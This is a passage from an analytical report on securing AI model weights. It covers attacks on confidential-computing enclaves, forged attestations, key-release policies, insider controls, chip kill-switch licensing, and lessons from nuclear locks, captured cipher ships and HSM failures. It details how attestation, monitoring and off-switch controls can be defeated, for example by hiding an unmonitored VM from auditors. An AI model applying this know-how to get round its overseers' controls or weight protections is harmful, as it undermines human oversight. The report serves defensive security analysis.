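Writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value recurs or stays the same. If the observer also knows some of the values, they can gradually compile what Intel (2025) calls a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary".

How useful such a dictionary is depends on how many values are possible. A location that contains only "yes" or "no" needs two entries. A random block of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and no dictionary could cover them. Model weights are probably closer to the random block, because eight 16-bit weights fit into one block. Keys can be easier to extract than weights because programs often process a key in small pieces, each with few possible values. However, HyperTheft shows that patterns in memory can also reveal a lot about a network.

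Randomizing the encryption would hide the repetitions. Intel's earlier SGX chips for desktop computers had stronger memory protection, but Chuang and colleagues explain that it covered at most 512 megabytes. The designers gave up that protection so that server enclaves could handle up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update, so servers that use them will have the weakness for as long as they are in service.

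AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. This helps against attacks like HyperTheft, which observe through software. It does not stop an attacker who taps the wires between the processor and memory, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine with the feature enabled.

The designers also gave up freshness, the assurance that memory contains the latest version of the data. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers. If someone blocks a new line from being written, the old one is still readable. DDRop exploits this by making the processor accept stale data as current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The cloud security company Fortanix had reported a potential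 attack of this general type to Intel a year earlier.

### What one stolen signing key allows

Reading one server's memory harms that server's users, but stealing the key that signs its attestations is worse because it also affects people who have never used the server.

A key service can judge an enclave only by its signed report. Intel certifies a key on each machine, and that key is used to authenticate the machine's reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server in good standing. They could then sign any report on any computer, without an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

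Stealing an attestation key from one machine does not weaken the enclaves on untouched machines, but it lets an attacker forge reports that the weights' owner cannot distinguish from real ones. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor with the right measurements, the attacker can use that one key to obtain everything the service releases.

An attacker can buy a server, take it home and spend as long as they like stealing the key there, instead of at the data centre where the model runs. This is the most damaging consequence of the physical attacks, and guards at the developer's data centre can't prevent it.

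In WireTap, researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep its data private. The network then sent them the secret seed that its members share. A service that releases a model's decryption key also relies on attestation to decide who receives a secret.

In another attack on Secret Network, Chuang and colleagues skipped attestation and took a key directly from the memory of a genuine member's enclave, which gave them access to the network's master key. Better attestation wouldn't have stopped this attack. Every server that runs a model holds the same weights, so an attacker with physical access to any approved server could try to steal them in a similar way.

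Chipmakers are another point of failure. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid attestations without having the chip. This includes the manufacturer, anyone who hacks it and possibly its government. Attestation also relies on public-key signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms in their joint statement of December 2026 on cryptographic weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect these signatures.

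### Reaching NVIDIA's GPUs through the processor

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU's confidential mode works only alongside a processor enclave. That enclave is supposed to confirm that the attestation comes from the GPU attached to it.

An attacker who can forge a processor attestation can also pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Chuang and colleagues did this using a genuine NVIDIA attestation and two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without enclave protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek for its article *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that protected virtual machines are the "trust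 anchor" of NVIDIA's system, so breaking them breaks GPU attestation too.

The same trick could send the decryption key for model weights to an ordinary computer. The researchers didn't try this, and a carefully designed key service might detect it, for example by checking that the processor and GPU belong to the same registered server. A service that checked only whether each attestation was valid would miss it.

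An attacker with physical access to the right server could target the GPU instead. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that directly probing the hardware could reveal the weights, because they are unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. The paper doesn't demonstrate this on a GPU in confidential mode. Such an attack is presumably much harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because the GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip.

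Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights across memory in a changing order, so that a raw copy would be difficult to reassemble. They say they aim to make an attack harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The delay might be useful, but a thief with a complete scrambled copy could work on it indefinitely.

### A leaked key compared with leaked weights

A thief with a working attestation key might be able to request the decryption keys for every model that the service protects, including ones the developer hasn't trained yet, whereas a stolen copy of the weights is only one version of one model and loses value as better models appear. The thief would still need the encrypted files, which the white paper's design lets the developer keep in ordinary cloud storage.

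The thief can also use an attestation key to deceive the original model's users, which stolen weights alone don't allow. According to The Hacker News, the TEE.fail researchers said they could read users' data and return incorrect output while attestation appeared to succeed.

However, a developer that learns that a key was stolen can remove the compromised chip from its list of approved chips. The key is therefore the more valuable thing to steal only until someone notices the theft. After that, the damage depends on what the thief has already obtained with it.

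An attack on an enclave may take a long time to detect. A forged attestation looks like a normal one, and KU Leuven says that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The Hacker News found no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but this is only mildly reassuring because an attack could have gone unnoticed.

### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel, citing a paper it published in 2021, says such attacks are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, so it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the standard catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack on newer memory doesn't change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are also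 outside the protection it offers.

Intel says that an integrity-checking mode in its newer server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. Intel makes no such claim about attacks that only observe memory traffic, like WireTap and TEE.fail.

NVIDIA excludes physical attacks too, according to Wombatech (2025), which reproduces a report by Ars Technica. The report criticizes all three chipmakers for promoting enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main dangers. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, said customers who install such servers on their own premises may not realize that physical attacks are out of scope.

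Excluding physical attacks is defensible. No processor can easily protect itself from someone with a soldering iron and unlimited time, and a vendor that admits this is more honest than one that promises otherwise. The complaint about the marketing is much harder to answer, because a customer who buys the product to avoid trusting the operator must still trust the operator to guard the building.

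### Whether guards make up the difference

Large cloud data centres have good physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Someone using an interposer there would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data, and several people might notice. According to the post, it is reasonable to rely on such protection against most threats, which seems fair if the thief has no inside help.

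However, guards cannot stop someone from extracting keys from a machine elsewhere, so the owner has to check that each attestation comes from a particular processor in a known building. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the approved processors individually or verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud.

A list of accepted processors should be practical for an AI developer, which usually knows which data centres it rents, unlike a public blockchain, which is meant to let strangers join with their own machines. Someone has to update the list whenever a technician replaces a processor, which is tedious but manageable. Some risk remains, because a large fleet gives insiders many targets. If each of 10,000 listed processors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its key in a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one loss would be about 10 percent. Using a list is still far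 better than accepting every genuine processor in the world, including those that attackers own.

Cloud providers could help by signing a statement that a given chip is theirs. The post found that Amazon and Microsoft already provided something like this. For Intel's and AMD's virtual machine enclaves, Google did so only in a managed service for running containers, though work on broader support was reportedly under way. Intel had published a standard for such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but hadn't released the tools for it. The post reported no known equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

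Insiders remain a problem even with a perfect list. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the post, though *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats an estimate of three minutes. DDRop also takes minutes to install. The SL5 draft allows guards up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, and a maintenance technician with a valid badge might not set one off. The draft's two-person rule for protected areas would help more than a faster response.

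A government might be able to use legal pressure instead of opening a server. The post warns that the United States could compel a cloud provider to cooperate through a national security letter, a demand for records that forbids the recipient from revealing it. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The post also speculates, without evidence, that Intel and AMD keep copies of the keys in their chips and could be forced to hand them over. A power to demand records may not cover those keys. For a developer worried about foreign spies, the larger concern is probably a data centre in a country whose government could apply similar pressure.

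Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, has argued for the more modest goal of making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. In remarks that the post quotes, she called removing the host from the circle of trust a "bad" threat model because no layer of security is bulletproof. On this view, an enclave makes it harder for a dishonest operator to get at the data, but customers still have to trust the operator to some extent.

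Using enclaves this way is sensible in a well-guarded data centre, where an attacker needs either an unpatched flaw and control of the host, or a few unobserved minutes with the right server. It is poorly suited to servers on a customer's own premises, where the customer is the person the enclave is supposed to keep out and also controls physical security. Yet letting developers place their weights there is one of the main commercial reasons for attested release. Until chipmakers change how they encrypt memory, these developers must either put a tamper-responding enclosure around the server or accept that a determined customer could probably take the model.

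## Whether launch controls stop insiders and stolen copies

An attestation identifies the software on a machine, but it doesn't show who started it, whether the person who approved it had the authority to do so, or whether it is harmless.

Protection against unauthorized launch depends heavily on who controls the release policy, which lists the software and machines that may receive the decryption key. How much the hardware helps varies a lot depending on whether the attacker is an outside intruder, an insider who can edit that policy, or a thief who already has a decrypted copy.

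### An intruder without signing rights

If the enclave stays secure, the hardware protects well against an intruder who has taken over some of a cloud provider's servers but can't sign software or edit the release policy. Secure boot blocks altered firmware, and the key service won't release the key to an altered loader. Requiring two people to approve changes keeps the intruder from gaining signing rights by taking over a single employee's account.

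The intruder can still use the software without changing it, as the group that gained access to Claude Mythos apparently did. An intruder might also start an extra copy of the approved software on an approved machine. The copy's attestation would be genuine, so a key service that checked nothing else would release the key.

A developer could close that gap by having the key service also require a signed launch order that names the model, the machine and an expiry date. The approved software would still have to check who is sending it questions, which is an ordinary login problem that attestation doesn't solve.

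### An insider who can change the release policy

An employee who can edit the release policy can copy the weights without breaking the enclave. They can approve a loader that saves a copy, and the key service will then give it the key, with every attestation accurate. Secure boot doesn't help much either, because the insider can leave the firmware alone and change only the loader that runs on top of it.

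Dual authorization is the control that matters here, but only if the key service enforces it. If the second approval exists only in an office ticketing system, anyone who administers the key service can skip it. Emergency accounts and the procedure that restores the policy from a backup need the same enforcement.

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar rule for their hardware guarantees, which would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approve it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers. An update could also change the rules for accepting later ones, and this kind needs the strictest approval, because otherwise two people could approve a minor-looking change that lets one of them act alone from then on.

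A second signature adds little protection if the signer doesn't understand what they are signing. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, requires both people to have clearance and understand the task. A reviewer who sees only a hash can't meet that standard. Even with a reproducible build, someone has to read the source code, and a skilled insider may hide a flaw in it.

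The developer's rules also don't bind the chipmaker's staff. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that an attacker could recruit one of them to add a backdoor or produce modified firmware, or could use a stolen signing key to produce the firmware. Secure boot would accept the modified firmware as genuine.

### Splitting a key among three people

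Developers can enforce dual authorization mathematically by dividing a key into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 20. A computer picks a random step, say 7, and adds it once for Ana, twice for Ben and three times for Carla:

Ana: 20 + 7 = 27
Ben: 20 + 14 = 34
Carla: 20 + 21 = 41

Ana and Carla can rebuild the key together. Their shares differ by 14 and are two steps apart, so each step is 7. Subtracting one step from Ana's share of 27 gives the key, 20. Ana alone knows only that the key and the step add up to 27. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so one share gives no information about the key.

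Two-of-three is popular because it handles both theft and absence fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 2 percent chance of betraying the developer in a given year and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the three turn traitor is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 percent

| Who can use the key | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that nobody can use it in an emergency |
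|---|---|---|
| One person | 2% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |

Assuming independence is optimistic, because three colleagues who report to the same manager and use the same laptop software might all fall for the same trick. It therefore makes sense to give the shares to people in different departments, or even different organizations.

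Rebuilding a key also puts the whole key on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. Separate signatures are safer for policy changes. Each person keeps their own signing key, and the key service accepts a change that carries two valid signatures. Petrie suggests something similar for government licences, with perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators having to sign each one.

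Neither method suits routine work. Servers in a large fleet restart all the time, and people who had to approve every restart would soon approve them without checking them. Human approval is more realistic for changes to the policy, use of the master key and the launch of unusually dangerous models.

### A thief with a decrypted copy

None of these controls helps once a thief has a decrypted copy of the weights on other hardware. The thief's server passes secure boot because its firmware is genuine, and secure boot doesn't restrict which model the server runs. The thief no longer needs the key service or anyone's approval.

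An off-switch attached to the model has the same limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with Mithril Security in which a model's owner leases it to an untrusted borrower. The model runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's hardware, and the owner can shut it down with a switch that the borrower can't remove. But the switch works only while the weights stay in the enclave. The institute acknowledged that the demonstration wasn't ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed to be addressed.

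A thief's own data centre may look legitimate to auditors. Gloria Z describes how an operator could show them an attested virtual machine while running a second, unmonitored one on the same server. Neither virtual machine can access the other's contents. An operator who left 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre unmonitored would have 100 GPUs for running a stolen model, and Asad and Grunseid needed only four to run a model with 229 billion parameters.

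### Chips that need permission to keep working

Stopping that thief would require a chip that the thief cannot use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. The licences are mainly meant to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, but they could also stop someone from running a stolen model on those chips.

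Petrie's 2024 design would do this in firmware. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number that prevents reuse, and allows a set number of clock cycles. His example allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero. He estimated that existing chips with common security features, apparently including NVIDIA's H100, could support this within a year. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also suggested starting with firmware, on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely.

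Firmware gives a physical attacker a single target. Petrie's (2025) *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip instead. Each block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. If no licence arrives, the block stops doing a simple job the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of an H100.

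The main version of these blocks stores only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. This is an advantage over attestation, which researchers have defeated by stealing signing keys from processors.

These designs still fit the problem of stolen weights rather poorly. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, but a weight thief might need to unlock only a few. The licence also covers the chip rather than the model, so anyone with licensed chips could run a stolen model until the authorities found out and stopped renewing the licences.

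Above all, periodic authorization works only on chips that have it. Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. A firmware update could reach chips already sold, but their owners would have to install it, and a thief has no reason to. Many chips are already out of reach. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill over 56,000 eight-GPU servers.

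Whoever signs the licences also becomes a target. Petrie warns that a thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends backups in several places, a quorum of independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. He would also make licences last for a few days so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work, but a thief with a licensed chip could use it for the same few days.

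NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in disabling controls create a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that had a backdoor for the US government and turned out to have serious flaws. The comparison is a bit unfair to Petrie's blocks, which are not a secret backdoor and have no channel for reading anyone's data. But NVIDIA is right to worry about concentrating so much power in a few signing keys, and a quorum reduces that danger without removing it.

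American legislation is heading towards tracking chips rather than switching them off. As of November 2026, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA had privately told him this was feasible. A related proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), states that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Neither measure would stop a chip from running a stolen model.

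### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on US nuclear weapons, are the best-documented attempt to keep people from using something already in their hands. The locks never replaced rules about people. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls".

Permissive action links (PALs) were introduced to address a custody problem. In December 1960, a congressional delegation visiting NATO bases found armed American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and one young American sentry on guard. The following year, a report from Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the weapons' engineering, recommended coded controls and a "two-man rule", according to the National Security Archive (2022). In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered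 PALs for US weapons assigned to NATO.

A PAL stops someone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a terrorist, an ally acting alone or a disobedient officer. Early versions used a four-digit code, while later ones used longer codes and locked out or disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. PALs don't stop a person who has the code or a reckless order from someone entitled to give it. Attested release has much the same strengths and weaknesses, because a person can have the encrypted weights without having the key.

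The Department of Defense requires a nuclear weapon to always detonate when the President authorizes it and never otherwise. Engineers can quantify part of the second requirement. For example, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. That limit covers accidents, but nobody can calculate a determined person's behaviour in the same way.

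A code lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but a lost code or a dead battery could also block a lawful order. Early permissive action link (PAL) equipment in Europe had trouble with its batteries and chargers. The armed services were wary enough of the locks to insist on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link.

The services' management of the locks is less reassuring than the engineering. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

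The Navy didn't use PALs on its submarines and relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew. But a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could fire a missile by tampering with the launch circuits, according to the National Security Archive's account of a declassified history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official. The Navy's first proposed fix didn't satisfy the officials responsible for nuclear safety, and the Navy eventually made changes that cost millions of dollars.

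Stevens also objected to the Army's plan for the Pershing II missile, because launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before takeoff. An Army captain eventually solved the problem with a coded device on the missile's first stage. In both cases the existing controls left a dangerous launch path uncovered, and officials found it only because somebody kept looking for gaps.

AI developers will face the same temptations. A release policy that approves every recent version of the software, or an emergency account that everyone on the night shift can use, would be equivalent to a launch code of eight zeros, because the hardware would protect very little even if it worked perfectly.

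### Where the comparison fails

A warhead cannot be copied, so a thief has to take the original, which still contains its lock and which its owners can see is missing. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a decrypted copy has no lock. Engineers could bury a permissive action link (PAL) so deep inside a warhead that bypassing it would ruin the weapon, but weights are only numbers, so their locks have to be in the encryption or the machine around them.

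Building a warhead also takes rare materials that inspectors can detect. Gloria Z argues that this makes warheads easier to control than AI, and that chips are perhaps the nearest equivalent to uranium or plutonium. But chips are general-purpose products with many legitimate owners, which is partly why licensing them would be much harder than managing launch codes for a few thousand weapons.

Nuclear weapons and AI models also differ in how often people use them. A President may never send a nuclear release code, whereas a commercial model answers questions all day. Requiring two people to approve each use is therefore practical for a nuclear launch but not for a chatbot. People can approve the decision to deploy a model, but software has to handle everything after that.

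Finally, the military screens the people around its weapons in a way few companies could. The Department of Defense requires a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview before anyone starts nuclear duties, and it keeps evaluating people afterward. An AI developer that copied the code lock but not the screening would rely on two-person approval from people it knew much less about.

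## What happened when destructive fail-safes were used

Nobody has publicly reported an AI accelerator erasing or disabling itself to stop a real theft, and the explosives work presented at BSides involved only tests. Better evidence comes from other fields, where military crews had to destroy secrets before capture, attackers targeted banks' HSMs, and security features locked people out of their own computers.

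This record overrepresents failures. If a crew sinks all its code machines in deep water, the enemy has nothing to display and the crew's government has no reason to publish a report. A bank whose HSM erases its keys while a burglar drills into it would probably not disclose the break-in or the erasure. The known cases therefore reveal a good deal about how destruction fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

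### The USS Pueblo

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship on its first patrol. It carried cipher machines, their keys and several hundred documents about signals intelligence. North Korea held the crew for 11 months, and American officials then interviewed them to find out what they had managed to destroy.

The crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy the documents, according to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*. An order to prepare came fairly early, but nobody started destroying anything until the North Koreans opened fire. Some of the crew tried to burn papers in two or three trash cans in a passageway. Others filled weighted bags to throw overboard, then laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out, but only one bag went into the sea. NSA estimated that North Korea got 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents.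 The range is wide because nobody knew how many torn pages the North Koreans could piece together.

The interception equipment survived even better, with only about 5 percent of it damaged beyond repair. The crew had few axes and sledgehammers and little room to swing them. Their blows to the front panels jammed the equipment in its racks, so when they realized the parts inside were mostly intact, they couldn't pull it out to destroy them.

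NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) gives a slightly longer time for destroying the cipher machines, 30 to 45 minutes. The crew spent 15 to 20 minutes of that time on a single machine and its rotors. By the time they reached the last machine, the North Koreans were on board and nobody could find a big enough hammer or axe. One crewman thought that, apart from one smashed component, this machine could work again. The crew threw a few circuit boards out through a porthole, but no complete cipher machine and none of the repair manuals.

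Automatic zeroization would avoid most of these problems, since erasing a 32-byte key takes no tools and almost no time. The late start is a more general problem, because people are reluctant to destroy something valuable before they are sure they have to. The Pueblo's crew were sure only once they were under fire. A sensor could trigger erasure without that delay, but it couldn't judge whether the threat was real.

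### Keys that should already have been gone

Some of the damage came from things the ship had no reason to carry. It had four cipher machines it couldn't use because their keys had been left ashore. It also had old keys from November and December 1967. Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so the November keys were overdue before the ship left Japan in January. The Navy had mailed a list authorizing the destruction, but the post office returned it as undelivered. The rules required the crew to destroy the keys even without the list.

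Officials assumed that the crew had done so, so for most of a year nobody reviewed the messages that the old keys had protected. The January keys exposed 24 days of messages, and the old keys exposed up to 61 more days. NSA believed that the crew would also have destroyed the rest more effectively if there had been less of it.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with the forgotten checkpoints and backups that RAND warns about. A server that responds to tampering can erase only the keys it holds, so the owner needs an accurate list of what those keys unlock and where other copies are.

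The owner also needs to know whether the erasure worked. The Pueblo's crew couldn't say exactly which keys they had destroyed, so NSA had to assume that North Korea might have all of them. If a server stops responding after a break-in, its owner should make the same assumption.

### Why captured machines did limited damage

The United States told everyone using the main captured keys to stop the next day. It also replaced the keys for later months, so the capture didn't expose messages sent with the new ones. This worked because American planners expected to lose cipher machines occasionally. In February 1969, defence officials asked whether the capture would speed up research on new equipment. Howard Barlow, who ran communications security at NSA, replied that the agency relied on daily key changes to keep messages safe after a machine was lost.

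NSA rated the threat from the lost machines as minimal because an enemy would still need the keys. It didn't know that the Soviet Union was getting those keys from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer. The National Security Archive notes that a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow a few days after the capture, and that officials suspected the cargo came from the ship. If so, the Soviets had both the machines and the keys.

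Tamper response doesn't help if an insider has already sold a copy of the key. It also can't erase what the people who run the system know. NSA estimated that interrogating the USS Pueblo's technicians saved North Korea three to six months of technical analysis.

### The EP-3 at Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days. An investigation by the Navy and NSA became public only in 2017, when the press published documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden (The Intercept, *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*, 2017).

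The keys were a much smaller problem this time. The crew threw most of them out of the aircraft, and within 15 hours of the landing the United States had replaced every key on board except a worldwide one for GPS. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* rates the damage from lost cipher equipment and keys as low. It attributes this mainly to the design of the equipment, which is built on the assumption that an enemy will eventually get hold of it.

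The intelligence equipment had no such protection. China obtained sensitive equipment for intercepting communications and large amounts of technical data. The investigators rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence against China as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with a concerted effort. They rated the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China as low. Both ratings are for the worst case, in which China made full use of everything it found. By July 2001, the United States hadn't detected any changes in other countries' communications resulting from the loss.

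| | USS Pueblo, 1968 | EP-3, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to destroy material | 20 to 45 minutes, depending on the estimate | Enough to throw out everything sensitive, according to investigators |
| Keys | Presumed captured; main current keys withdrawn the next day | Mostly thrown out; nearly all replaced within 15 hours |
| Interception equipment | About 5 percent destroyed beyond repair | Sensitive equipment captured |
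| Documents and data | 50 to 80 percent of documents captured | Large amounts of technical data captured |
| Main problems | Late start, confusion, poor tools, surplus material | Little training, no quick way to destroy computers, surplus material |

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* reports that the crew started destroying sensitive material as soon as the pilot decided to land on Hainan. But the aircraft was loud and badly damaged, and they had to prepare first to bail out, then to ditch in the sea, and finally to land. The investigators concluded there was still enough time to throw all the sensitive material out. They mostly blamed inadequate training, but also found that there was no standard way to destroy computers and electronic media quickly.

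A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew and recommended regular destruction drills, according to CBS News. The two conclusions are reasonably consistent, because it is hard to blame the crew for not following a routine they had not been required to practise.

### Why model weights are harder to protect than messages

The EP-3 investigators recommended protecting intelligence equipment with the approach that had worked for keys. They wrote that the goal should be "safeguarding information, not destroying material". One promising method was to encrypt laptops so that a captured one would be useless. This supports encrypting weights and controlling the keys rather than relying on anyone to smash or blow up hardware in an emergency.

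Replacing keys won't protect weights as well as it protects messages, though. A new key keeps future messages secret, but an enemy can still use a captured key to decrypt old messages it has recorded. The NSA worried about this after the Pueblo's capture because the Soviet Union was recording American communications on a massive scale.

As with those recorded messages, if a thief copies encrypted weights and later gets the key, the developer can't protect that copy by re-encrypting the original. The United States could take 15 hours to replace the EP-3's keys, but a server under attack must erase its key before the thief can read it. A developer could gain some time by guarding the encrypted files almost as carefully as the keys.

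### HSMs whose sensors had nothing to detect

In 2001, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, the first HSM to reach the top level of US certification. The card was running IBM's standard software for cash-machine networks, and flaws in that software let them export keys through ordinary commands, without touching the enclosure.

Bond had previously described a theoretical attack that didn't account for how banks protect their systems in practice. Clayton and Bond (2003) carried out a practical version on a real 4758 in a simulated bank, aiming to extract the key that a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, they report collecting the data they needed in a single 10-minute session. The code-breaking, done away from the card, took about two days on a $995 circuit board. The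 attacker had to be an insider with access to the card and one particular permission.

Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* reports that a US government agency had validated the physical security of devices like the 4758, but not their software. The attack is therefore not evidence against the enclosure, which may have been as good as IBM said, but it does show that certifying the enclosure doesn't guarantee the keys are safe.

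Clayton and Bond worried more about the bank's ordinary monitoring than about the tamper sensors. They thought intrusion detection might expose the theft, so an attacker would have to finish the code-breaking within a few days. In this case, having someone read the logs would have been more useful than improving the enclosure.

A later attack didn't even require access to the building. In 2019, researchers at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, reported flaws in how another manufacturer's HSM processed commands. The flaws let them take its keys remotely without logging in, so again there was no physical tampering for the sensors to detect.

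Attackers have sometimes bypassed the tamper sensors. In 2008, another Cambridge team got around the tamper protection in two certified card terminals, the devices shoppers use to enter their PINs, and could record card details and PINs. Terminals are much cheaper than the best HSMs and have weaker protection, so this attack doesn't show that a Level 4 enclosure would also fail.

The command-interface attacks are probably the more worrying precedent for AI. They extracted keys from the 4758 even though it was designed not to reveal them, and RAND's proposed SL5 device could leak weights in the same way. A device that runs a frontier model would need far more complicated software than a banking card, with frequent updates and input from many users, so there would be more places for a similar flaw. A hardware limit on outgoing data might at least slow the theft.

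### When protection locked out the owner

HSM manufacturers expect some devices to erase themselves when nobody is attacking. Thales's Luna HSMs erase their contents after three failed logins in a row by the chief administrator. This stops someone from guessing the password, but an administrator who has forgotten it can also trigger the erasure. IBM warns that its cards become permanently unusable if their batteries run out. The cold in an unheated cargo hold could also trigger the temperature sensors that protect a card from an attacker who tries to freeze it.

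Nobody appears to have published figures on how often these accidents happen. Organizations that restore their keys from a backup have no reason to report the accident, and those that lose their keys permanently have a reason to keep it private. The manufacturers' warnings show that accidental erasure is possible, but not how frequent or serious it is.

If the owner has a backup of the keys, an erased HSM means only some downtime and perhaps a new card.

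In the best-known recent lock-out, on 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update erased no data, but to repair a computer, a technician often had to start it in a special recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption system, the technician might first have to enter a 48-digit recovery key.

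BitLocker commonly works like a small version of attested release. A security chip in the computer releases the disk key only if the start-up measurements match the expected ones, so an unusual start-up can leave the disk locked. The chip applies the same check whether a technician is making an emergency repair or a thief has taken the laptop apart.

Owners who had their recovery keys got their data back, though recovery was slow for those with thousands of machines. Some organizations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed, and had to repair those servers first. An AI developer could create the same problem by running its key service on the same software as its model servers, since one bad update could stop both.

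Something similar happened in Germany when a fault cut off some of the connectors that link doctors' practices to the national medical network. The connectors' security settings prevented technicians from fixing them remotely, so the service provider had to visit every affected practice. Healthcare IT News reports that all of the connectors eventually regained contact with the network.

| What happened | What the owner needed | Permanent loss |
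|---|---|---|
| An HSM erases itself and the keys have a backup | The backup and a working HSM | At most the device |
| An HSM erases the only copy of its keys | Nothing would help | The keys and everything that depends on them |
| The CrowdStrike outage locks an encrypted disk | The recovery key | None if the owner had the key |
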